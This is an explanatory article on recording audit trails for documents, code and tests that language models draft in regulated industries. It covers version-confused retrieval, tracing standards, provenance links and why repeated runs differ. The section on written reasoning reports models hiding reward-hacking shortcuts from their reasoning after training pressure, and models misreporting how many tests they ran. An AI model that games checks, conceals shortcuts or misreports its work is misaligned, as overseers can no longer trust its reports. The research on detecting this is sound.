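# Audit trails for documents, code and tests generated by language models in regulated industries

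## What an audit trail of a machine-written document is

An audit trail is a protected, time-ordered record of who or what created a document or piece of data, who changed it, who approved it, and when. Drug manufacturers keep such records for laboratory results and production data so that an inspector can later work out what happened without relying on anyone's memory. Companies that make medicines, medical devices and cars now use large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to draft requirements, hazard analyses, source code, tests and quality procedures. Each of these is an *artifact*, a work product that the company keeps as part of a regulated process and may have to defend.

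A human author can usually explain a draft afterwards, though not always well, but a language model retains nothing from a session once it ends. If someone later asks the model why it wrote a certain number, it generates new text that may not match what happened. Even the reasoning a model writes out while it works is weak evidence. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of methods for tracing such systems, class it as a self-report, not an observation of the computation behind the output. So the company has to record, during the run, whatever it will need later. Regulators have already encountered machine-written quality documents. In its warning letter *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faulted a drug maker for not properly reviewing specifications and procedures that AI had written.

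### How a language model writes text

A language model takes a text and computes the probability of each possible next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. Anthropic's *Glossary* puts a token at roughly 3.5 English characters for Claude models. The text the model works from is its *context*, which includes the instructions, any supplied documents, and whatever the model has written so far.

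The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives a simplified example in which a model continues the text "So long and thanks for" with one of only four candidate words. The model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The software then draws one word at random according to those probabilities, a step called *sampling*. It adds that word to the context and computes probabilities for the next one. This repeats until the model produces a special token that ends the text.

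The software generates a whole hazard analysis, including every number in it, by drawing one token at a time. The "30" in "within 30 seconds" is one or two tokens, drawn the same way as "the". Each draw changes the context for all later ones, so two runs that first differ at a single word can produce very different documents.

A setting called *temperature* controls how adventurous the draws are. The network first gives each candidate token a score $u_i$. The software divides the scores by the temperature $\tau$ and turns the results into probabilities:

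$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/\tau}}$$

In Jurafsky and Martin's calculation for the same four words, the probability of "all" stays at 0.44 at a temperature of 1 and rises to 0.59 at 0.5 and 0.95 at 0.1. Close to zero, the software almost always picks the most likely token, so in principle the same context produces the same text every time. Hosted models don't always do this. Anthropic warns that identical inputs can produce different outputs even at temperature 0, and *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) attributes this to rounding and to the way servers compute many requests together.

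### From a model to a pipeline

A model on its own has no access to a company's internal specifications, so a program supplies them through *retrieval*. The program splits the company's documents into passages and converts each passage into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for passages with similar meanings. It converts the request the same way, finds the passages whose embeddings are closest to the request's, and copies those passages into the model's context.

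Models can also use other software through *tool calls*. The model writes a command in an agreed format, such as a database query or a calculation, and the surrounding program executes it and adds the result to the context. An *agent* is a model that makes such calls in a loop, choosing each action itself until the task is done. This matters for record-keeping because nobody knows in advance which steps an agent will take. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) describes an agent that investigates a transaction twice and reaches the same decision through a different sequence of lookups. The decision alone does not show whether only the order changed or the agent consulted different information the second time.

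A *pipeline* combines these parts to produce an artifact. One execution of it, from the inputs to the proposed artifact, is a *run*, and each model call, retrieval, tool call, check or human action within the run is a *step*. *ReqGenX* (2026) describes a working pipeline for old software requirements. It splits the source document by section, breaks the sections into single statements, and generates new artifacts from those statements. Every section chunk carries the identifier of its document and section, and every artifact carries an identifier that links it to the statement it was generated from. Such recorded links are the artifact's *provenance*. The developers say that the links in their pipeline do not amount to complete industrial traceability.

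### An alarm requirement with the wrong number

An infusion pump delivers fluid or medicine into a patient's body at a set rate. If the line blocks, the patient stops receiving the drug, so the pump has to sound an alarm. Imagine a manufacturer whose alarm specification sets the longest allowed delay between blockage and alarm. Revision 3 of the specification allowed 90 seconds. Revision 4, now in force, allows 30. (The company, the revisions and both figures are invented and reflect no actual standard.) An engineer asks the company's pipeline for a blockage-alarm requirement and a test to go with it, and the run has five steps:

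1. **Retrieve.** The pipeline searches the document store for passages about blockage alarms. It returns a passage from revision 3, which nobody had taken out of the search index.
2. **Draft.** The model writes a requirement that the pump sound the alarm within 90 seconds of a blockage. It also writes a test: a technician clamps the line, starts a timer, and passes the pump if the alarm sounds within 90 seconds.
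3. **Check.** A script confirms that the requirement has an identifier and a measurable limit, and that the limit in the test equals the limit in the requirement.
4. **Human review.** An engineer reads both texts, rewords one sentence of the test and accepts them.
5. **Approve.** A quality manager signs, and the requirement and test enter the design file.

The fault is hard to see because the requirement and the test match. A pump that takes 80 seconds to sound its alarm will pass the test. The model copied the figure accurately from a document that the company had once approved.

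Similarity search is prone to confusing versions of a document. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy that changes from "30 days" to "60 days". The two versions lie at almost the same distance from any question about the policy, so distance alone cannot separate them. *VersionRAG* (Huwiler, Stockinger and Fürst, 2025) measured the effect with 100 questions about 34 versioned software documents. Ordinary retrieval, which fetched the five closest passages whatever their version, led to correct answers 58% of the time, while a system that tracked versions reached 90% with the same language model. On questions about a particular version, the scores were 55% and 100%. With a small model, the overall gap shrank to 47% against 55%. The researchers built both the benchmark and the version-tracking system.

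*ContextNest* (Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for controlling which documents an AI system may use, reports a milder result. On 30 queries designed to provoke stale answers, plain keyword search passed 90 to 93%, and the paper's own method passed 97%, a difference of one or two queries. The two experiments suggest that the rate of stale answers depends heavily on the documents and the questions. A company can avoid much of the problem by removing old revisions from its index. If it keeps them, even a low rate carries some risk, because reviewers who usually see the right revision have little reason to check for a wrong one.

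### Log, trace and audit trail

Software that runs such a pipeline already produces records, but whether they are enough for an audit depends on who has to be convinced.

A *log* is for developers. The *Observability primer* from OpenTelemetry, a widely used open project for monitoring software, defines it as a timestamped message that a program emits, not necessarily tied to any particular request. A line such as "09:14:02 search returned 5 passages" helps a developer check whether the search service was working that morning. If forty engineers were using the pipeline at the time, nobody could tell from that line whose search it was.

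A *trace* ties together the events of one run. OpenTelemetry builds it from *spans*, each of which records the name, timing and other details of a single operation. These spans nest under one span for the whole request. For a document pipeline, the trace is an ordered record of the run's steps, and it must show what each step received and passed on so that an engineer can explain a particular result. In the pump case, it would include the passage from step 1, the full text sent to the model in step 2, and the draft that came back. However, Kim, Miao and Liu (2026) point out in *LEDGER* that tools which expose every event still leave reviewers to work out which ones matter for a given conclusion.

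An *audit trail* is for a reader outside the team, often outside the company, who has no reason to take the developers' word for anything. FDA's *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018), guidance on drug manufacturing records, defines it as "a secure, computer-generated, time-stamped electronic record" from which a reader can reconstruct how someone created, modified or deleted another record. Its example is chromatography, a laboratory method that separates a sample into its components and measures them. The trail should contain the user's name, the date and time, the settings that turned the raw signal into a result, and the details of any reprocessing, which the documentation should justify. Language models raise much the same problem, because an engineer can rerun a prompt until the draft looks right, as a chemist can reprocess a signal until the result looks right.

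*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) calls for approvals, waivers and the reasons for them to be kept in the same record as technical events. An audit trail therefore links traces to people, versions and decisions, and it must let readers detect later changes. Many tracing tools seem to lack this last feature. Wang and colleagues found no mention of tamper-evidence or signatures in the descriptions of the tracing systems they reviewed. Without these protections, an outside reader has to trust whoever holds the file. Their selection was curated rather than exhaustive, so better-protected systems may well exist.

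This kind of protection usually starts with a cryptographic hash, a short string of fixed length that a public algorithm such as SHA-256 computes from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. Finding a second file with the same hash should be infeasible in practice, so anyone who has kept a document's hash can later check whether a copy is identical to the original.

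### Reconstruction, reproduction and correctness

*Reconstruction* means using stored records to establish what happened in a run. For example, an auditor opens the trace of the pump run and finds the passage from revision 3 that was sent to the model.

*Reproduction* means repeating the run and getting the same artifact. For example, an engineer submits the same request to the same model, with the same settings and documents, and gets the same requirement word for word.

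*Correctness* means that the artifact meets a standard outside the run. The pump requirement is correct only if its delay is 30 seconds, as specified in the revision in force.

None of these guarantees another. A pipeline that always retrieves revision 3 will always write "90 seconds", but repeating the number doesn't make it safer. If the model had happened to write "30 seconds" in a run that nobody recorded, the requirement would be correct, but the company could not show why. *Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems* (2026) argues that regulated users need a predictable, auditable procedure whether or not a given answer turns out right. That is a fair demand on the procedure, but the patient on the pump still needs the correct value, 30 seconds.

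Reconstruction and reproduction are the easiest pair to confuse, because some systems can "replay" a run and get an identical result. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a system that stores each model response and reuses it during replay instead of calling the model again. The replay matches the original run exactly, but the paper explicitly makes no guarantee that a new run would give the same result.

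Ojewale and colleagues note that an audit trail establishes the sequence of events but not their causes. This limit applies even to a complete reconstruction. In the pump run, a passage containing "90 seconds" came before a draft containing "90 seconds", but the model could in principle have produced such a common figure from its training data without using the passage.

### What an auditor would ask

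Suppose that five months after the approval a test engineer notices a prototype pump taking 70 seconds to sound its alarm, and passing. An auditor arrives and receives the requirement, the test and two signatures. Some of the questions are old ones. FDA suggests asking of any drug-manufacturing record whether people documented their work as they did it, and whether each action leads back to a specific individual. Others come with the technology: Sulpovar and colleagues would ask which version of a source informed the output and whether it was current at the time, while Ojewale and colleagues, in an invented case about an assistant that drafts clinical notes, have investigators ask how often clinicians accepted its text with minimal edits. For the pump, the list might run as follows:

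- Which revision of the alarm specification did the search return? Was revision 4 in the index that day, and if so, where did it rank?
- What exact text did the model receive, which version of the model was it, and with what settings?
- Did the figure of 90 seconds come from the retrieved passage or from somewhere else?
- Did anyone run the pipeline more than once and keep only the draft they preferred?
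- Which rules did the script apply in step 3, and could any of them have caught an outdated source?
- Could the reviewing engineer see the revision number, and what did that engineer change?
- Who approved the requirement, with what authority, and is the text in the design file the text that this person signed?
- Has anyone altered these records since?
- Would the same request produce the same requirement today, and would it have produced the right one if the search had returned revision 4?
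- Which other requirements and tests has the pipeline drafted from revision 3?

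## What is recorded at each decision

An auditor can answer most of those questions only if the pipeline stored the right details during the run. The prompt and the answer aren't enough. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, calls a record of just those two a transcript. In its example, an in-house assistant answers a question about executive pay using data the requester had no right to see. Even if the answer is accurate and the transcript complete, an auditor can't tell what the assistant retrieved or whether an access check ran. ISACA wants an audit trail to show who or what made the request, which data the system retrieved or refused, which controls were in force, and which model, configuration and data were active at that moment.

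An audit trail should record the run's *decisions*, the points where it could have continued in more than one way and the choice affected the artifact or later steps. In the pump run, the search software selected a few passages out of many, the model chose a wording, the script let the draft through, the engineer accepted it and the quality manager signed it.

### The run manifest

Some facts hold for the whole run, so the pipeline can record them once, in a *run manifest* that every step refers to. For the pump, the manifest would list the version of the pipeline's code, the prompt templates, a snapshot of the document index, the embedding model, the language model and its settings, the check script, the software libraries and the hardware. A company that uses a hosted model usually can't see the hardware. It should write "not disclosed" in that field, because a later reader can't tell a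 deliberate blank from an oversight.

The manifest can't cover what the model learned in training either. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of data provenance for language models, notes that models cannot currently trace their output back to the training data, and that the major developers keep that data secret. If the model produced "90 seconds" from its training, no record the manufacturer can keep will lead to the source.

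### What each step should leave

A manifest describes what the company meant to hold fixed. The step records describe what actually ran, and the two can disagree.

For the search in step 1, the record should contain the query exactly as the search engine received it, since pipelines often reword the engineer's request first. For each retrieved passage, it should include the document identifier, the revision, whether that revision was in force that day, the rank and score, and the text. It should also list the passages that ranked just below the cutoff. Without them, the auditor would find revision 3 but not revision 4, and couldn't tell whether revision 4 was missing from the index or ranked too low.

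The record of the drafting step needs to include the exact prompt sent to the model, after the pipeline has filled in its template, inserted the passages and cut whatever didn't fit. An engineer who later rebuilds the prompt from its parts may restore a sentence that the model never received. Requests can also contain unreadable parts, such as the "thought signatures" described in Google Cloud's documentation for its Gemini models. These are encrypted pieces of the model's earlier reasoning that the caller sends back. The service returns an error if a request that needs them omits them, so a company that saved only the readable text could not send the same request again.

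The record should include both the model name the pipeline requested and the name the provider reported, because a general name can point to a newer version after an update. It should also include the *route*, meaning the provider, the region and any gateway the request passed through. Some gateways forward requests to a backup model when the usual one is busy.

Settings also need two entries, one for the value requested and one for the value applied. According to Google Cloud, a Gemini request that doesn't specify a reasoning level gets the model's default, which is "high" for Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro but "minimal" for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. If a pipeline switches between models with different defaults and never sets the level, its logs will show the same empty field for very different amounts of reasoning.

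The audit trail should include the model's full response and the reason generation stopped, because a hazard analysis cut off by a length limit can look finished.

The record of each tool call should include the tool's version, the arguments as executed, the full result, and any errors and retries. The pump run had no tool calls in its drafting step, but suppose the old specification had read "1.5 minutes" and the model had used a calculator to convert it to seconds. The calculator would correctly return 90, and the fault would be in the argument. An investigator who knew only that the calculator ran and succeeded would learn nothing about that fault. Wang and colleagues also single out arguments, because a legitimate tool can become unsafe when its inputs come from an untrusted or incorrect source.

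The script in step 3 should record the version of each rule, the values it compared and the outcome. An entry such as "Limit in test 90, limit in requirement 90, pass" is barely longer than "pass", and it lets an auditor see immediately that the script compared the two limits only with each other, not with the specification in force.

For the human review, the pipeline should keep the draft both as the engineer received it and as the engineer left it, so that anyone can see that one sentence of the test changed and the number did not. It should also keep discarded drafts, so that the file doesn't contain only the run that someone chose. The approval record should include the manager's identity and authority, the time, a hash of the exact text the manager signed, and a copy of what the screen displayed. The screen copy helps distinguish a reviewer who saw a bare paragraph with no revision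 number from one who clicked past a "superseded" warning, which is a different mistake.

The record for the retrieval and drafting steps of the pump run might look like this. All the values are invented, and the hashes are shortened.

```
step: 1                      type: retrieval
span: a1                     parent: run-0417
time_utc: 2026-03-02 09:14:02
requested_by: engineer E-22  manifest: M-0417
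query_sent: "infusion pump blockage alarm maximum delay"
index_snapshot: specs-2026-03-01
filters: none                passages_passed_on: 5
result:
  rank 1   ALARM-SPEC  revision 3  SUPERSEDED  score 0.912
           text: "... alarm within 90 seconds of a blockage ..."
           sha256: 7be2...
  rank 2-5 (other documents, left out here)
not_passed_on:
  rank 6   ALARM-SPEC  revision 4  IN FORCE    score 0.897

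step: 2                      type: model call
span: a2                     parent: run-0417
time_utc: 2026-03-02 09:14:05
inputs: a1 ranks 1-5; template REQ-TPL version 12
prompt_as_sent: full text in store, sha256 5d03...
model_requested: vendor-model
model_reported: vendor-model-2026-01-15
route: company gateway > vendor, EU region
settings_requested: temperature 0; reasoning not set
settings_applied: temperature 0; reasoning high (default)
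stop_reason: finished
reasoning_returned: summary only
response: full text in store, sha256 e84a...
outputs: REQ-118 draft 1; TST-118 draft 1
```

With this record, an auditor can see within a minute that revision 4 was in the index but ranked one place below the cutoff. The pipeline could also have used these fields during the run. A rule that rejects any passage marked "superseded" would have stopped the process at step 1.

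### What existing software stores

Tracing standards already have a place for many of these fields, but software may not fill them by default. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines a span for each model call, named after the operation and the requested model. Its *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* defines a separate opt-in event that can hold prompts and responses, and teams can store it apart from the trace. A team that turns on tracing without changing any other settings may therefore record names and timings but no prompts.

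The fields also change between versions. According to Greptime (2026), a database company, version 1.37 of the conventions renamed the field for the model's provider, version 1.38 added an event for evaluation results, and version 1.40 added a span for retrieval. The manifest should record the version in use, because a search for an old field name will miss later runs.

*AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) presents a Python package that records more of the run. The package sorts an agent's activity into three "surfaces". The operational surface covers the program's own method calls, with their arguments, results and durations. The cognitive surface covers exchanges with the model, including raw prompts, completions and any plan or reasoning the package can extract from the text. The contextual surface covers traffic with outside systems such as databases, web services and file stores.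 Records from all three carry a trace identifier, a span identifier and a timestamp, so an engineer can match a database query to the model call that followed it.

For the pump, AgentTrace would probably capture the drafting step better than the search. It stores summaries of arguments and results for method calls, and for database queries it stores details including the query's structure and the number of rows returned. A count of five rows wouldn't show that one came from revision 3. A logging failure also never blocks the agent. This suits an online service, but a manufacturer, which can't defend an artifact that has no record, may prefer the run to stop. AlSayyad and colleagues describe the overhead as low but report no measurements.

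Telemetry from software that serves language models can fall far short of an audit trail. NVIDIA's documentation page *Agent Tracing* describes the trace from its Dynamo serving software as "best-effort profiling data, not an audit log". The trace contains the name and identifier of each tool the model called but deliberately omits the arguments. By default it also omits prompts and responses. An operator who wants them has to switch on a separate audit output and join the two files by request identifier. The record that closes a tool call should repeat the start time in case the opening record was lost.

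These limits are acceptable in a tool for finding out why an agent is slow, but they make "we had tracing switched on" a poor answer to an auditor. Even Dynamo's audit output won't cover the engineer's edits or the manager's signature, because those happen outside Dynamo.

### How the records are linked

Even complete step records are hard to use if nobody can tell how they fit together. OpenTelemetry nests its spans by giving every span except the top one the identifier of its *parent*. The pump run is the parent of retrieval and drafting, and a calculator call made during drafting would be a *child* of the drafting span. An engineer can see from the nesting which step another step ran within, but not whether the retrieved passage went into the prompt.

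PROV, a data model that the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published in 2013, can express that connection. It has three basic types. An *entity* is an item such as a passage, a prompt or a requirement. An *activity* is something that happens over time, such as a search or a model call. An *agent* is whoever or whatever is responsible for an activity. The term is broader here than in "AI agent" and includes the quality manager. Named relations connect the types. In the pump run, the drafting activity *used* the passage and *generated* the requirement, and the requirement *derives* from the passage.

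PROV has no relation for comparing what two items say, so it can't express that a passage justifies a requirement or conflicts with it. Wang and colleagues keep three PROV relations in their survey, give four others a stricter meaning and add two new ones:

| Relation | When it holds | Example from the pump | How to establish it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | The software supplied an item to a step | Drafting used the revision 3 passage | Software logs it |
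| Generate | A step produced an item | Drafting generated the requirement | Software logs it |
| Update | A new version replaces an old one in the same place | Revision 4 replaced revision 3 | Software logs it if the store tracks versions; otherwise someone infers it |
| Trigger | Something caused a step to happen at all | A failed check would trigger a new draft | Software logs it if the pipeline starts the step automatically; otherwise someone infers it |
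| Depend-on | Without the item, the step would have behaved differently | Without the passage, the draft might have had another limit | Someone infers it, for instance by removing the item and rerunning the step |
| Derive | One item's content is a transformation of another's | The model copied "90 seconds" from the passage | Someone compares the texts, or the model declares it |
| Support | One item, taken as true, justifies another | The passage justifies a 90-second limit | Someone judges the texts, or the model declares it |
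| Contradict | Two items cannot both hold | Revision 4 and the 90-second requirement | Someone judges the texts, or the model declares it |
| Invalidate | A later item with enough authority makes an earlier one unusable | Revision 4 and a requirement written while revision 3 was in force | Someone judges the texts, or the model declares it |

The survey classifies links by how they were established. An *instrumented* link is recorded by the software as it runs. An *inferred* link is worked out afterwards by a person or another model. A *declared* link is the model's own assertion, such as a citation in its answer, and is the weakest kind. A company should store this label with every link, because otherwise a citation that the model made up will look the same in the finished graph as a file transfer that the software recorded.

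Most people want a trace to show what a decision depended on. Logging alone cannot establish this. Dependence is a claim about what would have happened otherwise, so it requires a counterfactual replay or a similar test.

The nine relations don't include approval. Wang and colleagues considered an "authorized-by" relation but left open whether to include it, because the work they reviewed expressed authorization only indirectly. A manufacturer still needs such a relation, and can use PROV's agents to link the quality manager to the approval.

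### Influence and evidential support

An item has *influence* on a step in a run if the step would have gone differently without it. A passage gives *support* to a statement if the passage's truth would justify the statement. Influence and support are easy to confuse because they usually occur together in a good run. A third party can judge support from the texts alone, without knowing whether the model ever received the passage, as long as everyone has agreed in advance how strong the justification must be.

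If the search had returned a passage about a different pump with a 90-second alarm, and the model had copied the figure, that passage would have influenced the requirement without supporting it. Revision 4 supports a 30-second limit but had no influence because it never reached the model. Wang and colleagues call it a citation error when the model cites a passage that doesn't support its claim, and an attribution gap when it fails to cite one that does.

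The actual pump fault is harder to catch. The passage from revision 3 probably influenced the draft, and it also supports the draft, because a specification of 90 seconds, taken as true, justifies a requirement of 90 seconds. A reviewer who checked every claim against its cited source would find nothing wrong. The Update link between the two revisions reveals the fault, but a search index can easily lose that metadata. For errors of this kind, a company with a limited budget would probably do better to carry revision numbers through every step than to build an elaborate claim checker.

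### Whether written reasoning explains a decision

In the pump run, the model's written reasoning might include a line such as "The specification gives 90 seconds, so the requirement should too." This line would be useful to an auditor tracing the figure, but it counts only as a declared link because it is a self-report. A model can cite a passage it didn't use or rely on one it never mentions.

Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) tested how often models' written reasoning leaves out something that affected their answers. The researchers added hints about the answer to test questions and looked at cases where the model changed its answer to follow the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models are old, and drafting a requirement isn't much like answering an exam question, so the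 percentages may not carry over. But the cases resemble the pump run in that something in the context changed the answer and the written reasoning usually omitted it.

Training can make such omissions more common. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts (tricks that earn a high score without doing the task as intended) was accidentally extended to the model's written reasoning. Over the course of training, shortcut-related terms in the reasoning became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. These figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

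In a comparable run where the penalty did not depend on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. The affected run was small, and no production model came out of it. Google cites the run as an example of why it doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. A manufacturer that fine-tunes its own model could make the same mistake if it penalized drafts that disclosed a guess. The model might learn to keep guessing without disclosing it.

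A model's reasoning sometimes gives no warning that its report is false. *why do models task game*, a study mainly of DeepSeek v4 Pro, examines models that misreport the work they have done. Their reasoning often shows no plan to deceive, and a typical line is "Let me summarize what I've done." This matters particularly for test reports, because if a model writes that it ran twelve test cases when it ran nine, the reasoning may show no sign of the error, and an investigator would have to count the tool calls to find it.

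The stored text may not be the model's full reasoning, because some services return only a summary or none at all. In *Massive Regression*, a thread on Google's developer forum, users complained that Google's AI Studio had stopped showing Gemini's detailed reasoning. AgentTrace extracts reasoning only when the model's output contains it in a recognizable form. The record should therefore state whether the stored reasoning is complete, summarized or missing, as the "reasoning_returned" field does in the pump listing.

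Even a summary can help an investigator decide what to test first. If it mentions a 90-second limit in the alarm specification, the investigator can start by removing that passage to test whether the draft depended on it.

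## Why repeated runs differ and how to make them identical

An investigator can remove a passage from the model's input and rerun the step to see whether the passage affected the draft, but this works only if rerunning the step with the same input produces the same draft. Otherwise, if the alarm limit changes from 90 seconds to 30, the investigator can't tell whether removing the passage caused the change or the model would have written something different anyway.

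Ordinary variation between runs can be large. Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, asked commercial models whether public FDA documents showed that a device met a given requirement. One requirement called for a study with at least two blood glucose meters and at least ten measurements per glucose level on each meter. Claude Opus 5.5 received exactly the same request five times in one day. It answered "Satisfied" once, citing precision studies that used ten meters, and "Not satisfied" once, citing other studies in the same document with five meters and two replicates each. The other three times it answered "Cannot determine".

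Several mechanisms produce such differences, and a remedy for one usually leaves the others in place.

### Sampling and the seed

The most familiar cause is the random draw of each token. The software takes its random numbers from an algorithm that turns a starting number, the *seed*, into a sequence that looks random but is always the same for that seed. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, write a single model call as

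$$Y = D_\lambda\big(P_\theta(\cdot \mid S),\, R\big)$$

Here $P_\theta(\cdot \mid S)$ is the set of token probabilities the model computes from the current state $S$, $D_\lambda$ is the sampling procedure with its settings, and $R$ is the state of the random number generator. If all of these are the same, the text $Y$ is the same. Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draw.

Both methods assume that the model computes the same probabilities every time, which it often doesn't. Users of hosted models may also be unable to choose these methods. Suzuki tested fourteen *deployments*, each a model reached through a particular route, such as the provider's own interface or a cloud platform. Eight rejected a temperature of 0, and four accepted it but, according to Google's documentation, ignored it. On a company's own server, the seed may not control the draw either. *LLM-42* (Gond,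 Kamath and colleagues, 2026) reports that a standard sampling function in PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, gives varying results when the server handles several requests together. The serving software SGLang replaces this function with one that uses a hash to compute its random numbers from the seed.

### Rounding

Computers store most numbers approximately. The single-precision format, FP32, keeps 24 binary digits of a number, or about seven decimal digits. Near 100,000,000 it can store only multiples of 8, so it rounds 100,000,001 back to 100,000,000. The order of a calculation then changes its result:

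$$(100{,}000{,}000 + 1) - 100{,}000{,}000 = 0$$
$$(100{,}000{,}000 - 100{,}000{,}000) + 1 = 1$$

Language models often run in a much coarser format called BF16, in which the next number after 1 is 1.0078125. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043, which is just large enough that adding it to 1 rounds up to 1.0078125. If it adds them to 1 one at a time, each sum rounds back down to 1. In FP32 both orders give the same result.

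A model computes every token's score from very long sums of this kind, so adding the numbers in a different order gives slightly different scores. Rounding alone doesn't make results vary between runs. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from Thinking Machines Lab, repeats one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, the type of processor that runs most language models, and gets identical bits every time. Two runs differ only if something changes the order of the additions.

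### Batching

On most servers, the order in which numbers are added depends on other people's requests. A server processes many requests together as a *batch* because this uses the GPU far more efficiently. The small programs that do the arithmetic, called *kernels*, divide long sums differently depending on the size of the batch. With few requests, a kernel may split a sum into parts, add up the parts at the same time and then combine the results. With many requests, it may add all the numbers in sequence. An engineer's request might share the server with three others in the morning and thirty in the afternoon, and its scores will differ in their last digits. Willison (2025) quotes Thinking Machines Lab's conclusion that this varying load is the main reason nearly all hosted models give varying output. Varying load also affects output on servers without GPUs.

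Such tiny differences usually have no effect, because the most likely token stays the same. They can change the output when two tokens are nearly tied. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run. In another run on the same question, "have" got 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The software picked the most likely token each time, so it wrote "know" in the first run and "have" in the second.

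From that point on, the two runs have different contexts. Gond and colleagues ran 350 requests one at a time on a small model, then ran them again in shifting batches, and compared the first 512 tokens of each answer. Typically the first few hundred tokens matched, and some answers matched completely. After the first difference, most of the answers had almost no further stretches of matching text. A long hazard analysis is therefore more likely to vary than a one-line requirement, and everything after the first difference will tend to vary too.

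Rounding also matters when the temperature is above zero. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran ten test questions on four small models in batches of 2 to 16 and measured how much each token's probability changed. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 changed noticeably, while those close to 0 or 1 barely changed. The paper suggests that a single run might be enough to estimate how much rounding could affect a text. Where a service returns token probabilities, a manufacturer could store them for every number in a requirement. If "30" had a probability of 0.52 and "90" had 0.47, an engineer should check the source even if a second run gives the same number.

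### Changes by the provider

A company that uses a hosted model can't hold the provider's hardware, software or load constant, and sometimes the model changes too. During Suzuki's study, requests for "gemini-3.5-flash" through one of Google's two routes began to go to Gemini 3.6 Flash, while the other route still served version 3.5. Google had listed the change in its release notes and the responses included the new version's name, so a pipeline that stores both the requested and the reported model name would have caught it.

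The same study found that some of Gemini 3.8 Flash's labels changed from one day to the next, which no such field would reveal. The model labelled each document question the same way in all five runs on the first day, so a company that tested only that day would have concluded that the labels were stable. The five runs on the second day also agreed with each other, but their labels differed from the first day's on one question through the first route and two through the second. The model's identifier was the same on both days.

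### Drift in retrieval

The model may also receive different passages. Many search indexes are approximate. They save time by comparing a query with only some of the stored passages, and which ones they compare depends on how the software built the index. Suzuki loaded the same 4,977 passages into hnswlib, an index of this type, in different orders and compared the top six results for 33 questions. Reversing the loading order left only 5 of the 33 result lists unchanged. In Elasticsearch, a widely used search engine, an identical rebuild changed 3 of the lists from the approximate search. The lists from its keyword search stayed the same until a document was added and then deleted, which changed one list, or until the index was split into three parts, which changed 30.

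This drift is fairly easy to avoid. Comparing the query with every passage in scope gave the same lists in all these tests, and most collections of specifications are small enough to search this way. With hnswlib, a more thorough search setting also gave the same lists.

In the pump run, revision 4 of the specification ranked one place below the cutoff. Routine maintenance on the index could have moved it up into the prompt. An engineer who reran the request afterwards might get "30 seconds" and attribute the original fault to chance, when the search results had changed.

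### Agents that take different paths

Differences between runs grow when the model acts as an agent, because the result of each action shapes the next one. Hydari and Iqbal point out that one different token can lead to a different search, different documents and a different conclusion. Tool results can also change between runs, for example when someone edits a database, and fixing the seed doesn't prevent this. To keep tool results identical, a company needs snapshots of the data or stored tool responses.

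*Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems* cites measurements by Yagubyan of six models on 19 tasks. Agents mostly kept their tool calls in the same order from run to run, with a mean similarity of about 0.87. The arguments in those calls were less consistent, at about 0.69. An investigator who compares only tool names will therefore miss much of the variation.

Saransh Dhage, who wrote that paper, tested whether a stricter program around the agent makes its runs repeatable. Two small open models each performed two invented tasks 100 times. One task was to calculate expected losses on 12 loans, and the other was to classify the 10 clauses of a contract. The program fixed the order of the steps, allowed one tool per step, checked each result and retried failures. The table shows the share of runs whose whole trace matched the most common trace.

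| Task and model | No controls | Fixed steps and tools | Fixed steps and tools, checked plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans, Qwen 2.5 7B | 91% | 93% | 98% |
| Contract, Qwen 2.5 7B | 79% | 68% | 100% |
| Loans, Gemma 3 27B | 42% | 55% | 100% |
| Contract, Gemma 3 27B | 56% | 38% | 100% |

Fixing the steps and tools significantly improved one combination, made two worse and had no clear effect on the fourth. Dhage found in the traces that the tool calls and results already agreed almost perfectly. The differences came from the plans the models wrote before they began, in which one run had "load_document" and another had "Load Document". The final version of the program required each plan to list its steps and tools in a fixed format, or *schema*, and blocked tool calls until the plan passed a check. That removed the remaining differences except in two runs, where the model failed to call a tool.

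Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, cite this result as a sign that researchers can measure the effects of such controls. It is less impressive than the last column suggests, partly because once a plan passes the check, the program logs the standardized list in place of the model's wording, so differences in wording can no longer appear in the trace. Both tasks also had one correct path from start to finish, which an agent searching for hazards doesn't have. With the controls, Qwen ran 14 to 25% faster than without them, and Gemma ran 41 to 47% slower.

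### Fixing the order of the arithmetic

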